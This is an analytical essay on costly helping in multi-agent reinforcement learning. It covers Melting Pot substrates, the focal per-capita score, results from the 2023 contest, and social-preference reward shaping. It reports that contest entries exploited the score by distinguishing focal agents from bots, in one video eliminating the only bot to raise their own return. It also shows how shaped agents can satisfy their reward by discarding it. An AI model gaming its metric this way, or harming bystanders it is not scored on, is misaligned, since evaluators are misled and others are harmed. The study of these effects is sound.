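The score does not count the bots' gain $b_B$. When there is only one focal agent, $b_F$ is zero and every costly gift lowers the score by its full cost. With several focal agents, a gift raises the score if $fb > c$, where $b$ is the total benefit, $f$ is the share of it that reaches other focal agents, and $c$ is the cost. This has the same form as Hamilton's condition for altruism to evolve, with membership of the tested population in place of shared genes.

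### Externality Mushrooms: feeding everyone else

Besides red and green mushrooms, this five-player substrate has blue ones, which reward everyone except the eater.

| Mushroom | Reward to the eater | Reward to each of the other four | Time the eater can't move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | none |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5 steps |
| Blue | 0 | 0.75 | 10 steps |

(There are also orange mushrooms, which cost the eater 0.1 and destroy each red mushroom with probability 0.25.)

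An agent that eats blue instead of red immediately gives up a reward of 1, plus whatever it could have eaten in the next 10 steps. The others gain 3 between them. By immediate rewards alone, this is clearly costly helping. Ignoring the lost time, it has the same ratio of benefit to cost as pulling the lever in the orchard.

However, mushrooms grow back according to what players eat. After a red meal, only red can regrow, with probability 0.25. After a blue meal, red regrows with probability 0.25, green with probability 0.4 and blue with probability 0.6. Suppose that each meal brings back at most one mushroom of each colour, and that the other players eat every new blue one. The first blue meal then leads to $0.6 + 0.6^2 + \dots = 1.5$ further blue meals on average. Each gives the first eater a reward of 0.75, for a total of 1.125, slightly more than the red mushroom would have given. The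 10 lost steps may still make blue the worse choice, but the sacrifice is much smaller than it looked. If the other players eat only red, the first eater gets almost nothing back.

The same uncertainty applies to green mushrooms. Willis and colleagues found that even a selfish agent did best by eating green, whereas *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) compares the game to Chicken, where the selfish choice is green only if everyone else eats red. The notes that Agapiou and colleagues wrote for each scenario support the second view. A lone focal agent among four green-eating bots should exploit them by eating red when it can. Among four red-eating bots, it should eat some green, because otherwise the mushrooms run out. Agapiou and colleagues expect this agent to finish with less than the bots around it, but it still earns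 more than it would by eating only red, so it is helping in its own interest.

A lone focal agent that eats a blue mushroom adds nothing to the score, while a red one would have added 1. But two of the four scenarios have three focal agents and two bots. In those, a focal agent that eats a blue mushroom gives 0.75 to each of the other two focal agents, which raises the focal mean by 0.5, while eating a red one raises it by only 0.33. So, leaving aside regrowth and lost time, whether the same sacrifice raises or lowers the score depends on how many of the beneficiaries are focal agents.

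All five players have the same abilities, so a recipient is weaker than the helper only if it has learned a worse policy.

### Gift Refinements: one token becomes three

Gift Refinements is closer to a pure donation game. Players collect tokens that appear on the map and can consume them for a reward of 1 each. A player can also fire a gift beam at another player. The giver loses one token, and the recipient gets three tokens of a more refined type. Refined tokens are worth no more than raw ones when consumed. A token can be tripled only twice, so one raw token can become at most nine. After that, the recipient gets only one token for each token given.

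The first two kinds of gift have $c = 1$ and $b = 3$, and the last has $c = b = 1$. A tester could therefore see how an agent responds to two values of $b/c$ in one world, much as Andreoni and Miller varied the price of giving for students. The agent can't choose the ratio freely, though, because the beam always takes the rawest type of token the agent holds.

The designers based the game on the *trust game*, an experiment in which one person sends money to another, the money triples, and the recipient decides how much to return. Two players who trust each other can both profit. If A gives B a raw token, B has three. If B gives one back, it triples again, so A ends with three and B with two, which makes A's first gift an investment.

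In one Melting Pot scenario, a single focal agent joins a group of bots that only collect and consume tokens. The bots never repay a gift, and the recipient gets three times what the agent gives, so the tester knows how much the agent loses and the recipient gains. This meets most of the requirements for a test of unrepaid sacrifice. However, the recipient isn't weaker than the agent, since the bots can collect tokens as well as anyone, and the score doesn't register the gift.

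Suppose each of six players collects 10 tokens and one focal agent gives away 4 of them, which become 12.

| What happens | Focal per-capita return | Mean return of the bots | Total for all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| One focal agent, no gift | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| One focal agent gives 4 to a bot | 6 | 12.4 | 68 |
| Five focal agents, no gift | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| One of the five gives 4 to the bot | 9.2 | 22 | 68 |
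| One of the five gives 4 to another focal agent | 11.6 | 10 | 68 |

Each gift raises the total by 8. The score falls from 10 to 6 when a lone focal agent gives to a bot, and rises to 11.6 when one of five focal agents gives to another.

The advice in the scenario notes follows from this score. A lone agent among bots that never give should not "waste any time gifting tokens". Five focal agents sharing the world with one such bot "should never gift to the background bot, as it would not reciprocate." When the bot is generous, the notes recommend taking its gifts without returning any, because it will keep giving anyway. By the standard of these notes, an agent fails the test if it gives tokens to a stranger and gets nothing in return.

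### Daycare: when does a selfish parent feed the child?

Daycare is the only one of the three substrates whose rules make one player weaker. It has two players, a parent and a child, and two kinds of fruit, which grow on trees and on shrubs. The parent can pick fruit from both and gets the same reward for eating either kind. The child can reach only the shrubs, can't tell them apart from trees, and can eat only one kind of fruit. Only the child knows which kind it likes, and all fruit looks the same to the parent.

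If the child goes 200 steps without eating, it has a tantrum and leaves the game for 100 steps, during which the parent gets no reward for eating. The child has weak abilities and partly depends on the parent, but the tantrum rule gives it some power over the parent. A parent that feeds the child may only be protecting its own reward.

To see when a selfish parent would help, suppose the child can't feed itself at all and the parent eats at a steady rate whenever it isn't busy helping. A parent that never helps earns reward for 200 steps, then earns nothing for 100, and so on. It can eat for two thirds of the time. A parent that feeds the child just before each 200-step deadline, and needs $h$ steps to do it, can eat for $200 - h$ steps out of every 200. Feeding the child is better for the parent when

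$$\frac{200-h}{200} > \frac{2}{3}, \qquad\text{that is, when } h < 66.7 .$$

So a purely selfish parent should feed the child whenever a feed takes less than about 67 steps. The table covers 600 steps for a parent that eats one fruit every 10 steps.

| Steps per feed | Fruit the parent eats if it never helps | Fruit the parent eats if it feeds the child every 200 steps | Gain or loss from helping |
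|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 54 | +14 |
| 60 | 40 | 42 | +2 |
| 100 | 40 | 30 | −10 |

In each row, the child gets three meals if the parent helps and none otherwise. The parent sacrifices something only in the bottom row.

A parent can also make a sacrifice when feeds are quick, by feeding the child more often than it needs to. Suppose a feed takes 20 steps and the parent feeds the child every 100 steps. The parent eats 48 fruit, whereas its best alternative, feeding the child every 200 steps, would give it 54. The extra feeding is costly helping because the parent gives up 6 fruit so that the child can have three extra meals. A tester who compared helping only with ignoring the child, which would give the parent 40 fruit, would conclude that the parent had gained.

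The threshold of 67 assumes that the child can't feed itself, but in the actual game it can sometimes pick fruit from a shrub. meltingpot-pz's *Daycare*, the documentation for a rebuilt version of the game, lists the child's chance of success as 0.3 per attempt. If the child would feed itself in time in half of the 200-step periods, a parent that never helps can eat 80 percent of the time, and feeding the child on a fixed schedule benefits the parent only if it takes less than 40 steps. A parent that watches the child's hunger, which both players can see, does better by feeding it only when it is running out of time. The notes recommend roughly this when the child is a bot that tries to look after itself.

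Discounting also lowers the threshold. Agapiou and colleagues trained their agents with $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward 200 steps ahead counts for about 13 percent of its value. With this discount, the threshold is about 45 steps. If feeds take 50 steps, a parent trained this way should learn not to help, even though helping would raise the return measured in the test. A parent that did help would look self-sacrificing if judged by its discounted return, but it would lose no total reward.

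A parent may also fail to help because it doesn't know what the child wants. If half the fruit is the wrong kind and each delivery takes 40 steps, a parent that guesses needs 80 steps per successful feed on average, so helping is no longer worthwhile. If the child can show which fruit it wants, each feed takes 40 steps and helping is worthwhile again. A neglected child in Daycare is therefore weak evidence that the parent is selfish.

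All four Daycare scenarios pair one focal agent with one bot. When the focal agent is the parent, the score is what the parent earns. Quick feeds that keep the child in the game raise the score, and slow or extra feeds lower it. According to the notes, the parent has to manage the trade-off between helping the child and feeding itself, which fairly describes what the score measures.

### Why use this score?

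The focal mean is a sensible choice for ranking learning algorithms. Agapiou and colleagues wanted one clear number for comparing training methods across every substrate, and many plausible alternatives don't work across the whole suite. For example, the total reward of all players is always zero in a zero-sum game, however well the focal agents play.

In one version of Harvest, an agent can guard a room full of apples and keep everyone else out. The agents could instead take turns, which might produce just as much in total and share it more evenly. Melting Pot's designers had never seen agents learn to do this, and they note that the score would not reward turn-taking, since it is "insensitive to the distribution of rewards over players".

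For other purposes, they propose two secondary measures, which Leibo and colleagues had suggested in 2021. The first is the mean return of the *bots*, which shows whether the focal agents harm or benefit those around them. The second is the inequality of the bots' returns, which shows whether that harm or benefit is spread evenly.

In the example with the lone giver, the mean return of the five bots rises from 10 to 12.4, so the first measure detects the gift. The second measure, the equality score, shows whether the gift went to a bot that had less. If all five bots had 10 tokens, the gift lowers the score from 1 to about 0.85. If the recipient started with only 2, the gift raises it from about 0.85 to 0.94. Neither measure shows whether the giver lost anything, and a clumsy agent that leaves most tokens on the ground also makes the bots richer.

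Melting Pot already has a way to estimate the giver's loss, although its designers built it to put different substrates on a common scale. They trained *exploiters*, selfish agents that practise directly on a single test scenario for a billion steps. An exploiter's return serves as a rough upper limit, and a random agent's return as a lower one. In a scenario with one focal agent, the exploiter's return also estimates the most that any agent could earn alongside those bots. The difference between that and a generous agent's return is the giver's loss $c$, plus whatever the agent loses through lack of skill. A log of gifts made or feeds delivered would help to separate the two.

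This works less well with several focal agents, because the exploiters then learn alongside one another and their return no longer measures what one agent could gain by changing its own behaviour. In some scenarios, exploiters also did no better than random agents. Agapiou and colleagues list these scenarios, and none is in Externality Mushrooms, Gift Refinements or Daycare.

### What trained agents scored

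The 2022 baselines were three standard learning methods, each trained three times per substrate for a billion steps. Agapiou and colleagues also trained *prosocial* versions, which shared their rewards. Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish ones, but they did better in some social dilemmas, including two versions of Harvest. In Clean Up, they were the only agents that learned to do significantly better than random. In 2021, Leibo and colleagues had also found that training on collective reward often produced agents that did worse with strangers.

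This doesn't show that prosocial agents are worse at helping. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that a shared reward makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its actions mattered, and that some agents become lazy because they are rewarded for others' work. That is plausible, but an agent that had learned to value everyone's reward might give to bots, which would also lower the focal score. We can't distinguish these explanations without the bots' returns.

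In *marl-jax*, Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar (2023) published separate figures for each scenario in two of the substrates. They used IMPALA, a general-purpose learning method, in both substrates. In Daycare, they also used OPRE, a method designed for unfamiliar partners.

| Scenario | Focal agents | Focal per-capita return |
|---|---|---|
| Daycare, helpful parent bot | the child | 0.9 (IMPALA), 0.3 (OPRE) |
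| Daycare, unhelpful parent bot | the child | 0.2, 0.0 |
| Daycare, child bot that shows what it wants | the parent | 109, 126 |
| Daycare, child bot that looks after itself | the parent | 155, 171 |
| Mushrooms, four green-eating bots | one | 548 |
| Mushrooms, four red-eating bots | one | 13 |
| Mushrooms, two green-eating bots | three | 293 |
| Mushrooms, two red-eating bots | three | 38 |

The trained children earned almost nothing, even with a parent bot that follows the child around and picks whatever fruit the child reaches for. Perhaps they had never learned to ask, because the parents they trained with didn't respond. The trained parents did well, and did better when the child didn't need their help. We can't tell from the parents' returns alone whether they mostly fed themselves or lost time feeding a demanding child.

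In Externality Mushrooms, the lone agent earned about 41 times as much among green-eating bots as among red-eating ones, so its score depended mainly on how generous the bots were. In training, where agents played only with others like themselves, they averaged 92, about a sixth of what one agent could earn among bots that fed everybody.

### The 2023 contest

The best evidence of what happens when people compete on this score is a public contest held in 2023. It used four substrates: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest (a berry-planting game), Territory (a land-claiming game) and a many-player prisoner's dilemma. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which had 51 scenarios that no team had been able to train on. Eight teams beat the best 2022 baseline.

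The organisers wanted to measure *cooperative intelligence*, which they defined as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. They chose scenarios in which an agent could do both. This makes sense for studying cooperation, but it directs attention away from cases where an agent can help others only by giving up some of its own goals. They ranked teams by focal per-capita return, which leaves out the bots' welfare.

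The winning team wrote its policies by hand. Its programs could tell focal agents from bots, which is useful because the score counts only benefits to focal agents. Teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns, and this problem was worst among hand-written entries. In one video of Territory, two focal agents raise the score by eliminating the only bot and then cooperating to divide the land between themselves.

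Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have used several measures of social welfare, and that ranking teams by their separate results on each substrate would have prevented teams from winning by excelling in only a few. They also admitted that they had expected learned policies and had not planned for hand-written ones. They had thought learned policies would not exploit the difference between focal agents and bots.

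Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the entries. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social skills it called for, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. For each entry, Tešić and colleagues estimated the chance $\theta_j$ that it could meet demand $j$, and a base rate $\rho$ for its success when a demand was absent. Its expected score in scenario $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is then

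$$\Lambda_i = \prod_j \big[(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j\big],$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the scenario makes demand $j$ and 0 otherwise. Because the terms are multiplied, an entry can't make up for lacking one skill by being good at another.

The high-scoring entries had higher base rates, meaning they did well in scenarios that called for no particular social skill. Some low-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity, convention-following and prosocial behavior toward newcomers. Tešić and colleagues think the leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation hardly mattered.

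That seems likely for the winner, given how its policies worked, but the estimates for the other entries are less reliable. Some demands appear in only a few scenarios. The analysis also kept only the seven demands that went with lower scores, and reported skill profiles only for entries whose scores the model could predict reasonably well. More importantly for costly helping, the "prosocial abilities" are all estimated from the focal score. An entry gets a high estimate for being prosocial to newcomers if its own agents earn a lot in scenarios with that label, even if they give newcomers nothing.

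The organisers planned a successor contest for language-model agents, held in 2024 in a text-based environment called Concordia. According to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, the contest tests how well an agent can find and use "opportunities for mutual gain". These opportunities do not include helping someone who will never repay the help.

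### Daycare with a shared reward

Some researchers use Melting Pot's games but change who gets the reward. In *CoDreamer*, Toledo and Prorok (2024) trained agents that send each other learned messages and tested them on four Melting Pot games, including Daycare. They replaced the individual rewards with a shared one, the sum of all players' rewards, and left out the scenarios with unfamiliar bots. Their agents clearly outperformed agents that learned without communicating.

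The summed reward removes the conflict between parent and child, because a banana counts equally for the parent whichever of them eats it. In the earlier example, where the parent eats one fruit every 10 steps, this moves the point at which feeding stops increasing the parent's reward from about 67 steps to about 77, if each fruit is worth 1 to whoever eats it. A parent that spends 70 steps on a feed still loses some fruit of its own, but a tester could see that loss only by recording the two players' original rewards separately. Toledo and Prorok were studying communication and coordination, and the change is reasonable for that purpose.

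In Softmax's *Daycare*, an online league in which people's AI policies were competing in October 2026, the child still can't reach the tall trees, and the parent still has to work out which fruit the child wants from its behaviour. But the parent earns a reward only when the child eats. It has no meals of its own to give up, so it sacrifices nothing by feeding the child.

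## What does an agent learn when it is rewarded for how others fare?

Melting Pot's prosocial baselines shared their rewards, which is the simplest form of *reward shaping*. Reward shaping adds a term to an agent's reward during training to change what it learns to do. Researchers often call such a term an *intrinsic motivation*, which covers any interpretable addition to a reward function, according to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025). Three such terms are meant to make agents care about one another, but they lead agents to make different gifts, and two of them can teach an agent to throw away its own reward.

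### Three formulas

In social psychology, *social value orientation* (SVO) measures how much weight someone gives to others' rewards relative to their own. It is written as an angle, with 0° for someone who cares only about their own reward and 90° for someone who cares only about others'. In the formulas below, $r_i$ is agent $i$'s reward and $\bar r_{-i}$ is the mean reward of the other $N-1$ agents.

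McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a *target angle*. The agent compares its own reward with the others' mean, and loses reward in proportion to how far the resulting angle is from its target:

$$\theta(R) = \arctan\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}, \qquad U_i = r_i - w\,\big|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta(R)\big| .$$

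The weight $w$ sets the size of the penalty. The agent's own reward counts in full whatever its target, so even a 90° agent gains 1 from eating an apple, before the penalty. A 0° agent is slightly worse than selfish, because it loses reward whenever the others earn anything.

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, replaced the penalty with a weighted sum. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* uses the same *linear* rule:

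$$U_i = r_i\cos\theta + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta .$$

*Inequity aversion* penalises gaps between agents. Hughes and colleagues took it from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0) .$$

The $\alpha$ term penalises an agent for earning less than others, and the $\beta$ term for earning more. Hughes and colleagues compare these terms to envy and guilt. They got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

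Agents rarely earn rewards at the same moment, so a step-by-step comparison would make an agent that had just eaten an apple seem better off than the others. The target angle and inequity aversion therefore use running totals that fade over time, $e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$, where $\lambda$ controls how quickly old rewards fade. The linear rule needs no such smoothing because it adds rewards instead of comparing them.

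### Which gifts does each rule favour?

Suppose that in a group of five, one agent can give up 1 so that one other agent gains 3. The mean reward of the other four rises by 0.75. Under the linear rule, the gift raises the giver's shaped reward when

$$0.75\sin\theta > \cos\theta, \qquad\text{that is, when } \tan\theta > \tfrac{4}{3} \text{ and } \theta > 53.1^\circ .$$

A 45° agent therefore refuses, even though researchers call this angle "prosocial". It gives its own reward the same weight as the *average* of the others, so each of the four counts for only a quarter as much as the agent itself. More generally, a gift that costs $c$ and gives one recipient $b$ is worthwhile if

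$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{N-1}{\tan\theta} .$$

This is Hamilton's condition again, with $\tan\theta/(N-1)$ in place of relatedness.

| Angle | Benefit needed per unit of cost, two players | Benefit needed per unit of cost, five players |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.73 | 6.93 |
| 45° | 1 | 4 |
| 60° | 0.58 | 2.31 |
| 75° | 0.27 | 1.07 |
| 90° | any benefit at all | any benefit at all |

The same angle therefore represents different degrees of concern in groups of different sizes. In a group of five, an agent needs an angle of about 76° to give everyone's reward equal weight. With two players, an agent at 60° will make gifts that reduce its own reward by more than they increase the recipient's.

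Eating a blue mushroom instead of a red one in Externality Mushrooms also gives the other players a total of 3 and leaves the eater with 1 less, so the threshold is again 53.1° if we ignore regrowth and lost time. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* reports that agents with high angles (60°, 75° and 90°) ate more of the green and blue mushrooms, while those at 0° or −15° preferred red and sometimes ate the destructive orange ones. This fits the calculation, but nobody tested whether a 45° agent would refuse to give up red for blue.

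The same study trained agents on a two-player prisoner's dilemma with $R=3$, $S=0$, $T=5$ and $P=1$. Under the linear rule, an agent should cooperate with a defector if its own angle is above 14°, and with a cooperator if its angle is above 34°. Agents at 60° and 75° should therefore cooperate whatever their partner does, and the prosocial agents in the experiment did learn to cooperate unconditionally. Selfish agents trained to play against this population learned always to defect. When an unconditional cooperator meets one of these defectors, it earns 1 less than if it had defected, and its partner earns 4 more. This fully counts as costly helping, although the partner is no weaker and ends up with the higher payoff.

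An agent with a target angle can satisfy its preference without helping anyone. Suppose the target is 90°, and the agent and the others each have 5. The observed angle is 45°, so the agent receives a penalty. If it throws away its 5, the angle becomes 90° and the penalty disappears, but the others still have 5 each.

An agent can do better by leaving an apple on the tree, even if nobody else could reach it. Its own reward counts in full, and McKee and colleagues gave the penalty a small weight (0.2 in one game and 0.1 in the other), but the agent earns the reward for an apple only once and incurs the penalty at every step. Suppose eating one apple brings a 90° agent level with the others. With $w = 0.2$ and angles in radians, it then loses about 0.16 per step. All the running totals fade at the same rate, so the angle stays at 45° until somebody earns another reward. If nobody does for seven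 steps, the penalties add up to more than the reward for the apple.

Inequity aversion has a similar flaw. In a one-off choice, an agent that is ahead of everyone will make the five-player gift if $\beta > 0.57$, because giving narrows its gap to all four others. It will throw away a reward if $\beta > 1$. Hughes and colleagues' value of 0.05 is far below both thresholds, but this penalty also recurs at every step. If the running totals fade by 2.5 percent per step, as in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, one apple adds about 40 to the agent's lead, summed over future steps, and so about 2 to its total penalty. An agent that stays ahead of everyone would then lose more by eating an apple than it gains.

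Under inequity aversion, an agent that has less than every other agent never gives, because giving reduces its own reward and puts it further behind. Inequity aversion is therefore the only one of the three rules that directs help towards those who have less than the giver.

Even so, such a reward does not always favour the worst-off. Suppose the other four agents could receive either (8, 8, 8, 0) or (6, 6, 6, 6). The mean is 6 in both cases, so neither SVO rule distinguishes between them. An inequity-averse agent with 10 is also indifferent, because its leads over the others total 16 in both cases. If it had 7, it would prefer the equal outcome, because three of the others would be ahead of it in the unequal one. Under the linear rule, an agent would rather give 3.1 to one of the agents with 8 than 3 to the agent with nothing.

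### When every agent is an altruist

McKee and colleagues tested the target angle in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies when an agent eats its last apple. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode of 1,000 steps. In each game, 12 populations had the same angle for every agent (0°, 45° or 90°). In another 80, the angles varied around a mean between 15° and 75°.

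| Population | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All 45° (prosocial) | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

The 45° populations earned little more than the selfish ones, perhaps because the angle depends only on the ratio of rewards. A 45° agent meets its target equally well whether everyone has 1 or everyone has 100. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) note in *Fairness over Equality* that a 45° target is in effect an incentive for equal rewards, and argue that this misleads agents who differ in how much they can earn.

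In HarvestPatch, the altruists collected more than two and a half times as many apples as the selfish agents but divided them very unequally. Their equality score of 0.29 is about what a population of 30 would have if nine agents split everything evenly and the other 21 got nothing. The typical altruist therefore probably got fewer apples than the typical selfish agent.

McKee and colleagues explain this as a way to resolve a conflict between agents with identical preferences. Every agent preferred that the others get the reward, but somebody had to take it. Most agents did the prosocial work, and a few specialised in collecting the apples despite this preference.

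This split also reduces the total penalty. Suppose five 90° agents have 20 apples between them. If each eats four, all five have an angle of 45° and miss their target by 45°, for a total of 225°. If one agent eats all 20, the other four have an angle of exactly 90° and no penalty, while the eater misses by 90°, so the total is less than half as large. The eater also gets the full reward for its apples, which offsets some of its penalty.

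The other altruists probably did sacrifice something, since they left apples they could have eaten, but it is hard to say how much of this restraint helped anyone. Leaving the last apple in a patch lets the patch recover, while leaving an apple where there are plenty may only keep the agent's own total low. The target angle rewards both kinds of restraint.

In Cleanup, mixed populations with a mean of 75° did best, earning 1,938.5 with an equality score of 0.87. McKee and colleagues credit diversity: agents with different preferences can settle into different roles without the population splitting into a few takers and many givers. This is plausible, but they trained no uniform 75° populations, so the advantage may come from the lower average angle. They did test both kinds at 45°, where the mixed populations earned slightly more in HarvestPatch, though results varied widely between runs,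 and both kinds earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Among the mixed populations, a wider range of angles was associated with slightly higher median returns in HarvestPatch when the average angle was high, but there was no significant effect in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues had chosen $w$ by testing altruistic populations, which may have put the others at a disadvantage.

They then studied one 75° population in each game more closely. Agents with higher targets ate fewer last apples, kept further from other harvesters and cleaned more of the river. They were also more likely to leave for the river while they could still see apples in the orchard. This is the study's most suggestive sign of sacrifice, because the agent passes up apples it could have eaten, and everyone shares what the cleaning produces. But the agent may return later to eat some of that fruit, and nobody reran the episodes to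 see what it would have earned by staying.

### Guilt, envy and acting in time

Hughes and colleagues found that guilt and envy worked in different games. In Cleanup, groups of five agents with guilt collected many apples, with two members doing most of the cleaning. Envy did not help in Cleanup, but it worked better than guilt in Harvest, where one envious agent in a group of five was enough to preserve the apples.

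That agent preserved the apples by punishing others. In these versions of the games, an agent can give up 1 reward to fine another agent 50. If an agent with $\alpha = 5$ is two apples behind one of its four rivals, the gap reduces its reward by 2.5 at every step, so a fine that closes the gap quickly makes up for the reward it gave up. The others learned to take less, and the apples lasted longer, but the group lost huge amounts of reward to fines. The punisher gave up some reward and others benefited from the surviving trees, but it also protected its own harvest, and the agents it fined lost far more than it gave up.

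Two small games show that inequity aversion can lead an agent to help others without sacrificing anything, or to harm them without gaining anything. In *Give apples*, an agent that already has twice as many apples as its neighbour can press a button that creates more for the neighbour, without giving up any of its own. Agents with guilt often pressed it. In *Take apples*, the poorer agent can destroy the richer one's uneaten apples but can't keep any. Agents with envy often destroyed them. Helping clearly reduced the helper's reward only in *Dictate apples*, where an agent with guilt gave away its own supply.

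Hughes and colleagues also found that the benefits of inequity aversion disappeared when the penalty for guilt or envy came some time after the act that caused it. They conclude that the penalty works partly as an early warning. Selfish agents find it hard to learn that eating too fast now will leave them with little to eat hundreds of steps later, and an immediate penalty teaches them restraint without requiring them to learn that connection.

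If a penalty added to an agent's reward teaches it to do what a more far-sighted selfish agent would have done anyway, the agent loses nothing by it, which makes it hard to claim that the agent made a sacrifice. Reward shaping can improve cooperation by instilling concern for others or by correcting short-sighted learning, and we can't tell which from a rise in the group's total reward.

Hughes and colleagues describe agents with guilt as quite exploitable, because guilt produced cooperation in Cleanup only when a large share of the group had it. A selfish agent can eat while the agents with guilt do the cleaning.

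Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, used human data to set the size of a guilt penalty. In their experiment, 40 people chose between a safe payment and a gamble, sometimes for both themselves and a partner. The researchers used participants' reports of their happiness to estimate how much worse people felt about a partner's bad outcome when they had caused it themselves. They then trained pairs of agents on a similar task, penalising the agent that chose a gamble if its partner did badly. These agents chose the safe option 46 percent of the time, close to the human rate of 48 percent, while selfish agents chose it 10 percent.

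The estimate behind the penalty has a standard error more than six times its size, so the close match may be partly luck. This guilt also did not produce costly helping as defined here. Both players face the same gamble, so when it has a higher average return than the safe option, an agent that avoids it gives its partner more protection against a bad outcome but lowers the expected return of both. The agents' total return fell from 22.7 to 18.4.

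### Letting evolution choose the rule

In 2018, *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* tried to avoid designing these rules by hand. Each agent had a tiny neural network that turned the recent or expected rewards of all five players into an extra reward. Agents learned from the game's reward plus this extra one, while a slower process of selection, based only on the game's reward, copied and altered the networks.

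In Cleanup, agents cooperated no better than agents without an extra reward when each had its own network, selection acted on each agent's own return, and groups formed at random. This suggests that a network that made an agent care about others lowered that agent's return, and so did not spread. Two changes produced cooperation. The first was to group cooperative agents together, but an agent that cleans then has partners who also clean, so it recovers part of what it gives up by cleaning. The second was to give all five players in an episode the same network and select networks by the group's total return. Networks could then spread even if they led some agents to lose reward for others' benefit. These agents did about as well as agents with hand-designed inequity aversion.

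The evolved networks differed between games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the networks combined influences of opposite sign, perhaps because agents also had to react when others took too much.

### More recent rules, and who pays

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* appeared online in July 2026, although its authors wrote it for a 2022 conference. It combines concern for others with concern for equality:

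$$U = \big(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\big)^{1/\rho} .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the agent's own expected future return, unlike the $\alpha$ for envy above. When $\rho = 1$, this is a weighted sum. As $\rho$ falls, the lower return matters more. With several other agents, each has its own term, so the rule can favour the worst-off. If an agent puts no weight on its own return and weights four others equally, then with $\rho = 0.5$ it values returns of (6, 6, 6, 6) at 6 and (8, 8, 8, 0) at 4.5.

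The main experiments could not test this, however, because they had only two agents. In a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs. Both cleaned in two runs with inequity aversion, and in none when the agents were selfish or shared a reward. When the weight on the agent's own return was very small, equality fell sharply, much as it did among McKee and colleagues' altruists.

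The totals and equality scores from this experiment give a rough idea of what each agent earned.

| Training | Richer agent | Poorer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 100 | 20 |
| Shared reward | 175 | 5 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 190 | 120 |

One agent did nearly all the cleaning in the selfish and shared-reward pairs. With a shared reward, the cleaner earned about 15 fewer apples than a selfish cleaner, and its partner earned about 75 more. This difference may not be a sacrifice by the cleaner, because the figures come from separate training runs and don't show what the same cleaner could have earned by acting differently. With the combined rule, both agents earned more than under selfish training, though each may still have been able to gain by cleaning less.

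*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) directly examines which agents give up reward for cooperation. Its experiments compare SVO, inequity aversion and *pure benevolence*, which adds a multiple of the others' mean reward to the agent's own. In some versions, agents could see each other's rewards. In other versions, each agent learned a model to predict its own reward, then applied it to other agents' behavior to estimate how well they were doing.

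In Cleanup with five players, benevolent agents that could see others' rewards collected the most, about 1,530 apples. The poorest agent earned nothing. The two poorest did 96 percent of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned. This is some of the strongest evidence of sacrifice in a large simulated world. If the other four policies had stayed the same, the poorest agent could almost certainly have eaten something by walking to the orchard, because the other cleaner would have kept apples growing. But the help went from the poorest agents to richer ones. Pure benevolence gives agents no reason to prevent this, because it counts an apple for the richest agent as much as an apple for the poorest.

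The best inequity-averse agents shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. They earned about 270 each, and their total was only 12 percent lower. They relied on estimates of others' rewards and a forecast of what each agent would earn later. Without that forecast, an agent that has just eaten looks much richer than one that has just cleaned, even if the cleaner is about to eat. When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents the true past rewards and a strong penalty for being ahead, the agents stopped eating altogether, which fits the earlier calculation with $\beta$. In experiments where agents saw only the area around them, the forecast made inequity aversion fail.

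Mohamed and colleagues also used *Escape Room*, where the penalty for helping is simpler. With five agents, three must pull a lever at the same step to open a door. Each of the three loses 1, and the two agents waiting at the door get 10 each. If exactly three are pulling, one who stops avoids losing 1, but the other four agents lose 20 in total. Under the linear rule, an agent should pull at any angle above 11.3° if it expects two others to pull. Selfish agents never learned to pull, while several kinds of agents with social rewards reached the best possible group return of 17.

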